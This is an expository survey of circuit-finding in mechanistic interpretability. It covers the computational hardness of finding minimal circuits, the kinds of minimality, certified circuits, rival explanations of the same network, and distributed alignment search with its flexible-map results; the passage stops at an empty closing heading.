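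Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder than finding one that works on a few because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. Checking it on one input takes one run, but 100 binary input variables have about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations to check. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found the same obstacle in the related problem of deciding which input features a system can do without. If a compact program computes the system's decisions, deciding whether even one feature is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Showing that a feature is unnecessary requires ruling out every possible counterexample, any one of which would show that the feature matters.

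### Four kinds of minimality

Since the smallest circuit is so hard to find, a researcher may settle for a weaker property. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal bits cancel in an XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, and it works if the XOR of those nodes is x₂ for every input.

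A circuit is **quasi-minimal** if it works and has at least one node whose removal breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal because it outputs x₂ after the cancellations, and without v₁ it always outputs 0.

A circuit is **locally minimal** if removing any single node breaks it. For example, {v₁, v₂, v₃} outputs x₂, but removing v₁ makes it output 0, and removing either v₂ or v₃ makes it output x₁ XOR x₂.

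A circuit is **subset-minimal** if no smaller circuit inside it works. {v₁, v₂, v₃} is not subset-minimal, because v₁ works alone. {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because together the two nodes output x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which is x₂, while v₂ alone outputs x₁ and v₄ alone outputs x₁ XOR x₂.

**Cardinally minimal** means that no working circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes. Only {v₁} qualifies, since no other single node equals x₂.

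The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal. Removing v₂, for example, changes the output to x₁ XOR x₂. The full set of six nodes is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₆ changes nothing while removing v₁ breaks the circuit.

Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 work. All 16 are quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality here rules out only the circuits that don't work. Of these 16, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is the smallest.

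### How many checks each kind takes

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes little computation because a binary search can do it. The search lists the parts of the network in any order and removes them from the front. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point in the list, removing one more part must break the circuit. If the circuit still works without the first half of the list, there is such a point in the second half. Otherwise, there is one in the first half. Repeating this step narrows the range to a single part.

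| Search | Checks for n parts | For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 15 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass, removing one part at a time | n | 32,491 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to n(n+1)/2 | 528 million | Locally minimal |

ACDC resembles the single pass, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general.

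Repeated passes can also end far from the smallest circuit. In the six-node network, a search that removes one node at a time can remove v₆, but then removing any one of the other five breaks the circuit. The search stops at five nodes, whatever order it tries them in, although one node would be enough. To get further, it would have to remove both nodes of a cancelling pair at once.

### When one pass is enough

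The search gets stuck because adding a node to a working circuit can break it. For example, {v₁} could work, {v₁, v₂} fail, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} work again. A test is monotonic if any circuit containing a working circuit also works.

With a monotonic test, a single pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose a smaller working circuit remained inside the final one. Then the search must have kept some node outside the smaller circuit. But when the search tried removing that node, the whole smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity the test would have passed and the search would have removed the node.

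Ordinary fidelity tests don't guarantee monotonicity. For instance, some heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely, so adding one to a circuit may turn a pass into a failure. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must match the network on every input in some region, even when the removed parts are set to any values they take on inputs from a region at least as large. Putting a removed part back into a circuit that passes should do no harm, because the test already covers the part's normal value.

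The proof also requires that any combination of activations from different runs be a state that some single run could produce. This condition can hardly hold exactly in a network with several layers. The activations in one layer determine those in the next, so most combinations of activations from two runs never occur in a single run.

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. Suppose a network works if it has part C and at least one of A and B. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal breaks the network, such as {C} or {A, B}. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. The smallest collections that do so are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are exactly the smallest working circuits.

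Finding the smallest such collection is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers often handle it well in practice. Even with only some of the blocking sets, the solver gives a lower bound, since no working circuit can have fewer parts than its answer. If that answer also passes the test, it is a smallest circuit.

### Circuits with a proof

A circuit that matches the network on a set of test images may fail on an image that looks the same to the eye. To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a region. They joined the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network and asked the program to prove that the two scores for the correct class never differ by more than a set tolerance. (For TaxiNet, which predicts a number used to steer an aircraft on the ground, they compared that number instead.)

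Each region contained three images and every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount per pixel. After each removal, one search tested the circuit only on the three images, while the other required a proof that it worked on the whole region. The parts were neurons in the MNIST network and filters, which detect patterns across an image, in the other networks.

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in the ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold in the whole region | Parts in the certified circuit | Time to certify |
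|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than half a second on average, but between half and nine tenths of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits hold throughout the region and have, on average, at most about three more parts.

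A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the activations that replace the removed parts. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages worked for the whole range of replacements in 33–63% of cases. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. Certified circuits were about the same size, and smaller on MNIST, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20. Finding them took between 3 and 90 minutes.

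These proofs cover very little of what a network does. When Hadad and colleagues made the MNIST regions five times as wide, the certified circuits grew from 16 to 29 of the network's 34 neurons, so they were hardly simpler than the network itself. The method is also slow. At the MNIST rate of about 18 seconds per check, checking each of GPT-2 small's edges once would take almost a week, and each check would probably take far longer in a model that size. Verifiers still have major difficulties with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

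For the blocking sets, the study used 50 single digits and a test that varied both the images and the replacements. It tried every group of up to three neurons, which took up to 6,579 checks per digit. In some runs, the simple search found a circuit in a single pass that was as small as the lower bound, so it was a smallest circuit if the test is monotonic.

### What the worst case leaves open

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every network. But the network in the party example was built only to encode a puzzle, and training may never produce anything like it. Many NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a sufficient circuit on a given input into a logic problem that has good solvers.

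They accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence is against it. Heuristic searches often return circuits that fail outside the test data or contain unnecessary parts, and the results vary with the task and the settings. This evidence is indirect, because a heuristic can fail even on an easy problem, as EAP does when the slope is zero.

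For some digits, a single pass found a circuit as small as the lower bound. This is better evidence that the smallest circuit can be easy to find in a trained network, though it comes from one network of 34 neurons. Edge pruning has found small, accurate circuits in language models, but without a lower bound, nobody can tell whether the smallest circuit is nearly the same size or a tenth of it.

Known structure can make it unnecessary to test every input. Simas examined a digit classifier whose input consists of 16 image blocks with four possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree, so its inputs fall into groups that receive the same prediction. Comparing these groups is enough to prove which blocks matter, without running every combination. A language model has no such ready-made groups, so someone would first have to find a comparable structure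 in it.

Redundancy could also make a search easier, because a heuristic is more likely to find a working circuit if the network contains many of them. But then the researcher has more rival explanations to choose from.

### Smallest doesn't mean right

We can't choose between {A, C} and {B, C} by size, and the usual criteria don't settle such choices either. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the formal versions of fidelity, completeness and minimality from the study of the John-and-Mary task. They report that a circuit can meet all three even when a smaller circuit also does.

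Which circuit is smallest also depends on the test inputs. If we test the six-node network only with x₁ = 0, then v₄ and v₅ both equal x₂, so {v₁}, {v₄} and {v₅} tie. The last two fail when x₁ = 1. Simas found a similar effect in the digit classifier. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 of the 16 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all possible combinations.

A test can be so lenient that a circuit with no neurons passes it, which leaves no explanation. This happened in one of the runs on digits, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that run from their results.

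Even when there is only one smallest circuit and it works on every input, it can be misleading. In the six-node network, v₂ can influence the output, although the circuit {v₁} suggests that it doesn't. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, setting v₂ to 0 in the full network changes the output from 0 to 1.

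## How many different explanations pass the same tests?

In a tiny network, a researcher can check each candidate explanation and count how many work. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for the XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

### Counting the explanations of one network

In a network with four possible inputs, a search found 85 circuits that compute XOR without error when everything else is deleted. Each circuit's neurons can be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that fit the activations, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

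They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR, and found 159 minimal mappings between groups of neurons and the algorithms' nodes, all with perfect IIA. Trying more algorithms could only have added to this number.

Wider networks had far more explanations:

| Median number of explanations | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
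| Circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single mapping, and none had a single interpretation. The circuits-first counts are lower bounds because there are too many candidate circuits to check them all and interpret each one that works. A network with hidden layers of five neurons has 40 connections and so about 1.1 trillion candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to logic gates.

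These totals count two explanations separately even if they differ only in a single connection or in the interpretation of one neuron, so the 45,500 explanations represent fewer than 45,500 distinct ideas about how the network computes XOR.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) looked at what makes equivalent circuits more common in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers again led to significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, and task complexity mattered more. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits, so the number of circuits can be high even when there is only one pathway.

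### Breaking the ties

A 2026 series of forum posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tried to choose between working circuits in an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons. The two best candidates were sets of nodes numbered 34 and 44. Adding noise to the inputs or using inputs far outside the usual range didn't show which was better. Intervening on the neurons inside each circuit slightly favoured number 34. Extreme interventions on those neurons didn't help to distinguish the circuits. Most circuits passed, probably because the interventions pushed the neurons to values where their outputs level off.

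*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, used four tests that swap activations between a clean and a corrupted run:

| Test | What to patch | A good circuit gives |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | Clean output restored |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | Clean output lost |
| Completeness | Clean remainder into the corrupted run | Clean output not restored |
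| Independence | Corrupted remainder into the clean run | Clean output kept |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score. So the tests that distinguished the candidates were the ones that patched the rest of the network, which most fidelity tests treat as background.

This settled which nodes belong in the graph, but not which edges. Number 34 has several variants that connect the same neurons differently, and they all had the same scores on all four tests. For some pairs of variants, neither contains the other, so the smaller one can't be called a summary of the larger. A natural next step would be to take the full network and cut the edges on which two variants differ, both one at a time and together. If the output never changes, the difference between the variants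 doesn't affect this behaviour.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't count every explanation that passes the same tests in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned edge masks for GPT-2 small with an added penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They also set all edges outside the circuit to zero, which is a stricter test than patching in activations from another prompt.

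On the John-and-Mary task, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

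The shared edges may also be important despite being few. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the two circuits were independent ways to do the task, the second should have kept working. Either it needs some of the 96 shared edges, or the other edges still in the model interfere with it.

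Twenty searches produced circuits with 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and a circuit with only those 11 edges was still correct on more than 90% of the sentences.

Within these 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge path that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to attention head 7 in layer 10 and then to the output. The path supplies only the head's "value" input, so the head can't attend to particular words and must average over the whole sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found that this head lowers the scores of names. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the path may work simply by lowering the score of "John" more. If so, the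 path is a shortcut that solves the task in isolation, and it is poor evidence about how the full model solves it.

The results of removing these edges from the full model fit neither a single essential path nor a set of spare parts:

| Edges removed from the three | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31–32% |
| All three | 31% |

None of the three edges is necessary by itself, but removing any two makes the model do worse than guessing. Removing all three from the circuits Chen and colleagues had already found reduced average accuracy to 52%. When they banned the three edges from the search, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They still found good circuits without the three edges when they split the sentences by the order of the names. This doesn't quite show that the edges are replaceable, because splitting the task makes it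 easier. If the names are in the same order in every sentence, the answer is always in the same position, and a circuit can succeed by copying the name there.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect rival explanations, based on the number of candidate graphs. If each of 20 edges adds between 0 and 1 to the model's output, there are about a million subsets of edges, with totals between 0 and 20. If we divide that range into 20,000 equal steps, at least one step must contain 53 or more subsets. Their totals differ by at most 0.001, which is too little to change an answer that has a clear margin. The theorem extends this idea to many dimensions, assuming that contributions roughly add up. However, it covers only outputs, and two circuits with the same total can still respond differently to an intervention.

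### One mechanism, many circuits

Some rival explanations look different only because a list of edges or neurons is a poor way to describe what they have in common. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Copying in the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

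Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to flip the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Two such subsets are probably not two separate mechanisms, because the effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of the effects of its neurons. Suppose each of 12 neurons contributes one point and three points flip the answer. Then there are 220 different minimal subsets, many of them with no neuron in common, but they all follow from the single rule of adding up the points.

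Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether different circuits do different things, using 75 circuits for continuing a repeated list of words. The circuits came from five models and from lists of rarer or more common words. Circuits for rare words had systematically different edges, but edges found only for one kind of word also helped with the other kinds. When the researchers added them to the edges shared by all conditions, accuracy on the other kinds rose 81–97% as much as on the kind they came from. In the four larger models, the researchers also swapped internal activations between lists of rare and common words, and the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

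To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised pairing. In six models where directly removing components had confirmed that the rules used different parts, the same tests detected the difference. This makes it more credible that the circuits for rare and common words perform the same computation. However, the edges common to all five conditions weren't enough to perform it. In the largest model, they recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of it.

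### Which rivals really conflict?

Two explanations conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention on the full network. A hand-built XOR network shows how rivals can pass the usual tests with or without such a conflict. Its first hidden layer has three neurons, which hold A OR B, A AND B, and a copy of A. The second has two:

- P is 1 if the OR neuron and the copy of A are 1 and the AND neuron is 0.
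- Q is 1 if the OR neuron is 1 and the other two are 0.

The output is P OR Q.

| A, B | OR | AND | Copy of A | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both XOR algorithms fit this network perfectly. *Either but not both* matches the first layer, because the output is 1 exactly when the OR neuron is 1 and the AND neuron is 0, regardless of the value of the copy of A. *One without the other* matches the second layer, where P is A AND NOT B and Q is B AND NOT A. The two algorithms describe consecutive stages of one computation, so both are correct. Either would be wrong only if it were presented as a complete account of the network's intermediate steps.

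If we delete the copy of A and P by setting them to 0, Q is 1 whenever the OR neuron is 1 and the AND neuron is 0. The remaining circuit therefore computes XOR without error, and it is smaller than the full network. But it gives the wrong account of the input (1,0), which the full network handles through P. A single intervention outside the circuit shows this. Setting P to 0 in the full network on this input changes the output from 1 to 0, but the circuit implies that P plays no part and the output should stay the same.

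Explanations of a single neuron can conflict too. The neuron whose activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on, fits either an OR gate or an AND gate. If later neurons use it only as an OR gate, changing its activation from 1 to 2 should not affect the output, and if they use it only as an AND gate, neither should changing it from 0 to 1. If both changes affect the output, neither explanation is right, and the network is using the count itself.

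Conflicts of this kind have also occurred with real models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to two published explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but they proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Even when researchers can't agree on a single explanation of a network, they might be able to tell whether two networks share an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a test for this. The test uses variants of each network, made by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how the network does the task. It compares a network's internal activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network to see which are more similar. If the two networks work the same way, the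 variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

The study tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 networks for each program, scores were high between networks running the same program, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the John-and-Mary task, scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

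The test can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers, and it can recognise partial similarity. But it still faces the problem of rival circuits, because researchers need a circuit to know which parts they can safely change. Variants built using a wrong circuit would no longer work the same way.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if the purpose is only to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to know what the XOR network will output can use any of the 85 circuits. But when a use goes beyond what the tests covered, one circuit is enough only if the others predict the same result for the planned intervention. Suppose a company wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model and finds a circuit for it. If another circuit can take over, deleting the first may achieve nothing,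 just as deleting one of the three edges in GPT-2 hardly affected its accuracy. So the company needs to know about the other circuits even if it doesn't care which is the best explanation.

Another proposal is to judge explanations by several criteria together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit improves its accuracy (on a logarithmic scale) minus its complexity. This definition compares an explanation only with slightly edited versions of itself, so several very different explanations can all qualify. Simplicity is also hard to apply, since explanations may rank differently by the number of parts and by the length of the description. Success on new data looks more promising, at least if the data include interventions for which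 the competing explanations predict different results.

More demanding criteria reduce the disagreement between circuits. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning on the John-and-Mary task with two goals. When the goal was only to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When the goal was to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 0.34, which is a large improvement, but the least similar circuits were still far from identical.

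There is also a risk that no candidate meets all the criteria. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines whether a circuit uses the same parts on different examples of a task and whether those parts are specific to the task. In five models, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent. With one scoring method, parts found in at least half of the examples made up 89% of a typical example's circuit. But these circuits were not very specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, and the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

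Passing several tests can also give false confidence. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. These tests checked whether the neurons matter, but not what they represent. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there is no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

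Language models can have this problem as well as toy networks, because they allow far more tests but also have far more candidate circuits. XOR has only four inputs, so a fidelity test can sort its 262,144 candidates into at most 16 groups, and many must tie. For GPT-2 small, marking 1,000 prompts right or wrong gives at most 1,000 bits of information, while singling out one subgraph takes 32,491. Finer-grained scores and tests on internal activations provide more information per prompt, but they would have to provide more than 32 times as much to single out one subgraph with 1,000 prompts.

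The experiments on language models also found rival explanations, so it is hard to dismiss the toy results as an artefact of small networks. Toy networks may still mislead us about what kinds of rivals to expect. Counting the explanations of an XOR network doesn't show how many of the rivals in a language model describe redundant parts, how many describe the same mechanism in different ways, and how many describe circuits that work only after the rest of the model is removed.

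## Does starting from a hypothesised algorithm narrow the choice?

A researcher who starts with an algorithm has to search for an alignment map instead of a graph. For example, writing down the algorithm *either but not both* fixes the graph's nodes, its arrows and the function at each node.

This search left more than one answer in the XOR network, where two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings in total. Those mappings could only match groups of neurons with nodes. Researchers now often use more flexible maps, and the more flexible the map, the less they can infer about the network from a high IIA.

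### When variables share neurons

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and interventions on the groups have the same effects as interventions on the variables. Some neurons may belong to no group. The hand-built network that compares two pairs of bits has a constructive abstraction, since two of its neurons carry "the first pair is equal" and two others carry "the second pair is equal".

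Trained networks rarely separate variables so cleanly. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned a harder version of this task. Earlier work had found no constructive abstraction in it because the variables overlapped in the same neurons.

For example, let L be 1 if the first pair is equal and R be 1 if the second pair is equal. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which hold L + R and L − R, and the network outputs 1 if L = R.

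| L | R | Neuron 1 (L + R) | Neuron 2 (L − R) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Take a base input with L = R = 1 and a source input with L = R = 0. Copying L from the source into the base should give L = 0 and R = 1, so the output should change to 0. But no choice of neurons to copy produces that output. Copying neuron 1 gives (0, 0), for which the output is 1. Copying neuron 2 changes nothing, and copying both reproduces the source run, which also outputs 1.

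The variables are easy to recover, though, because L is half the sum of the two neurons and R is half their difference. If we rewrite the base activations (2, 0) as L = 1 and R = 1, replace L with 0 and convert back, the neurons become (1, −1) and the network outputs 0.

Distributed abstraction allows the alignment map to recode a layer's activations with an invertible function before giving each variable its own group of the new coordinates. The function loses no information, so it can be reversed. To intervene, the researcher changes the new coordinates, converts them back into neuron activations and runs the rest of the network.

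### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, finds the recoding by training it. The standard version allows only rotations (strictly speaking, it also allows mirror images). Each new coordinate is then a weighted sum of the neurons, and the new axes are at right angles to each other. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number k of coordinates for the variable under test.
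2. Pick a base and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the output.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Replace the k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often, without changing the network's weights.
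6. After training on many pairs, measure IIA on new ones.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

new activations = base + V·Vᵀ·(source − base)

The columns of V are the k directions that carry the variable, and multiplying by V·Vᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. In the example, a single direction carries L, and it points equally along both neurons. The source minus the base is (−2, 0), and its part along that direction is (−1, −1). Adding this to the base, (2, 0), gives (1, −1), as before.

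In the trained equality network, a rotation of the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. The researchers supplied only the outputs that the algorithm gives under interventions, and did not have to specify how the activations represent "the first pair is equal".

Training the map to produce the algorithm's outputs is also the method's weak point, because a high IIA may then come from the map's flexibility rather than the network's structure. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers, which limits how much its flexibility can explain, but a neural network used in its place can have any number.

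### If any map is allowed, every algorithm fits

Suppose we allow any invertible recoding of each layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images but not of arbitrary real numbers.
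2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's nodes in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that themselves contain interventions.

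XOR illustrates how the proof works. If each of the four inputs produces a different pattern of activations in a layer, the recoding can give that layer two coordinates that each identify the input completely, say 1 for (0,0), 2 for (0,1), 3 for (1,0) and 4 for (1,1). The first coordinate stands for the OR node, which is 0 when the coordinate is 1, and 1 when the coordinate is 2, 3 or 4.

Now we copy the first coordinate from a run on (1,0) into a run on (1,1). The coordinates become 3 and 4, a combination that no input produces. Under *either but not both*, OR is now 1 and AND is still 1, so the output should be 0. The recoding hasn't assigned any activations to this combination yet, so we are free to choose some for which the rest of the network outputs 0. We choose activations for all 12 mixed combinations in this way. The OR node then has an IIA of 1, even if the network computes *one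 without the other*. With ordinary patching, the mistaken match between these two algorithms reached only 0.625.

The general proof uses all five assumptions. The second lets every coordinate identify the input. The third guarantees that suitable activations exist. There are infinitely many of them, because an output that scores highest by a clear margin still does after a small change in the activations. The first ensures that the mixed combinations can't use up all of these activations. The spare neuron in the fourth carries a record of earlier nodes into later layers. The fifth covers runs without interventions, whose outputs no recoding can change.

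The map in this proof is a lookup table that stores the algorithm's output for every intervention. It requires only that the network can produce each of those outputs. Proposing an algorithm therefore narrows the choice only if the researcher also restricts which maps are allowed.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. Training could still break it, since ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and can give different inputs the same output. The third can fail in models with a large vocabulary, because some words may never be able to get the highest probability, but this seems to be rare in practice.

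### What flexible maps do in practice

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, so the only choice is which ones to patch. The second is a rotation, as in standard DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, meaning that its input can be computed from its output. Adding layers or neurons makes this network more flexible.

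Their first task was hierarchical equality, the harder version of the bit-pair task. The input describes four objects with four numbers each, and the network has to decide whether the first two objects are equal exactly when the last two are. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons did this with over 99% accuracy. They tested three algorithms on it:

- *both equalities*: check each pair, then compare the answers
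- *left equality*: check the first pair, then do the rest in one step
- *first object*: copy the first object, then do the rest in one step

| Map | The two equality algorithms | First object |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of neurons | Usually the lowest IIA | About 50% |
| Rotation | IIA falls substantially in the third layer | About 50% |
| Reversible network | Near the maximum in every layer | About 50% |

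Guessing would give about 50%. A researcher who used only rotations would conclude that the network keeps the answer for each pair in its early layers and has mostly merged them by the third layer. If the maps are reversible networks instead, the layers no longer differ. So even a claim about where a variable sits depends on the kind of map.

Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80% for *both equalities* in the first layer. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

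The network kept the information about the first object, even though *first object* failed. When Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through the trained network, no two of them gave the same activations. The reversible map probably lacked the capacity to extract the information, since it could fit 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy but never got above 55% on the full set of 1.28 million. In the first layer, the closest inputs with the same answers for both pairs were 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for inputs with different answers. Training had apparently squeezed together inputs whose differences don't matter for the task. So a flexible map doesn't fit every algorithm in practice, but it can fail because of its own limits as well as because of what the network computes.

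Their second task, the one with John and Mary, used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the person giving the object is named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet reversible maps reached perfect IIA in models of every size when the weights were random. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained small models, though less accurately.

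Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and is near-perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
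| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, even with random weights |

The last row shows that a near-perfect IIA can be worthless as evidence that a model uses an algorithm. The first row is more encouraging for rotations, because they do poorly when the model can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards reading this as support for linear encoding but say they can't formalise the intuition. Rotations also sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

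The theorem doesn't cover many of these cases. The untrained models and the two small Pythias don't solve their tasks, which violates its fifth assumption, and the equality network takes real numbers as inputs, which violates the first. When IIA is high in these cases, it's more likely because the maps learned the task from their training pairs. They did more than memorise those pairs, since they also worked on new pairs of the same kind. On the John-and-Mary task, however, they failed for names that hadn't appeared in training.

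### Does a map that always exists explain anything?

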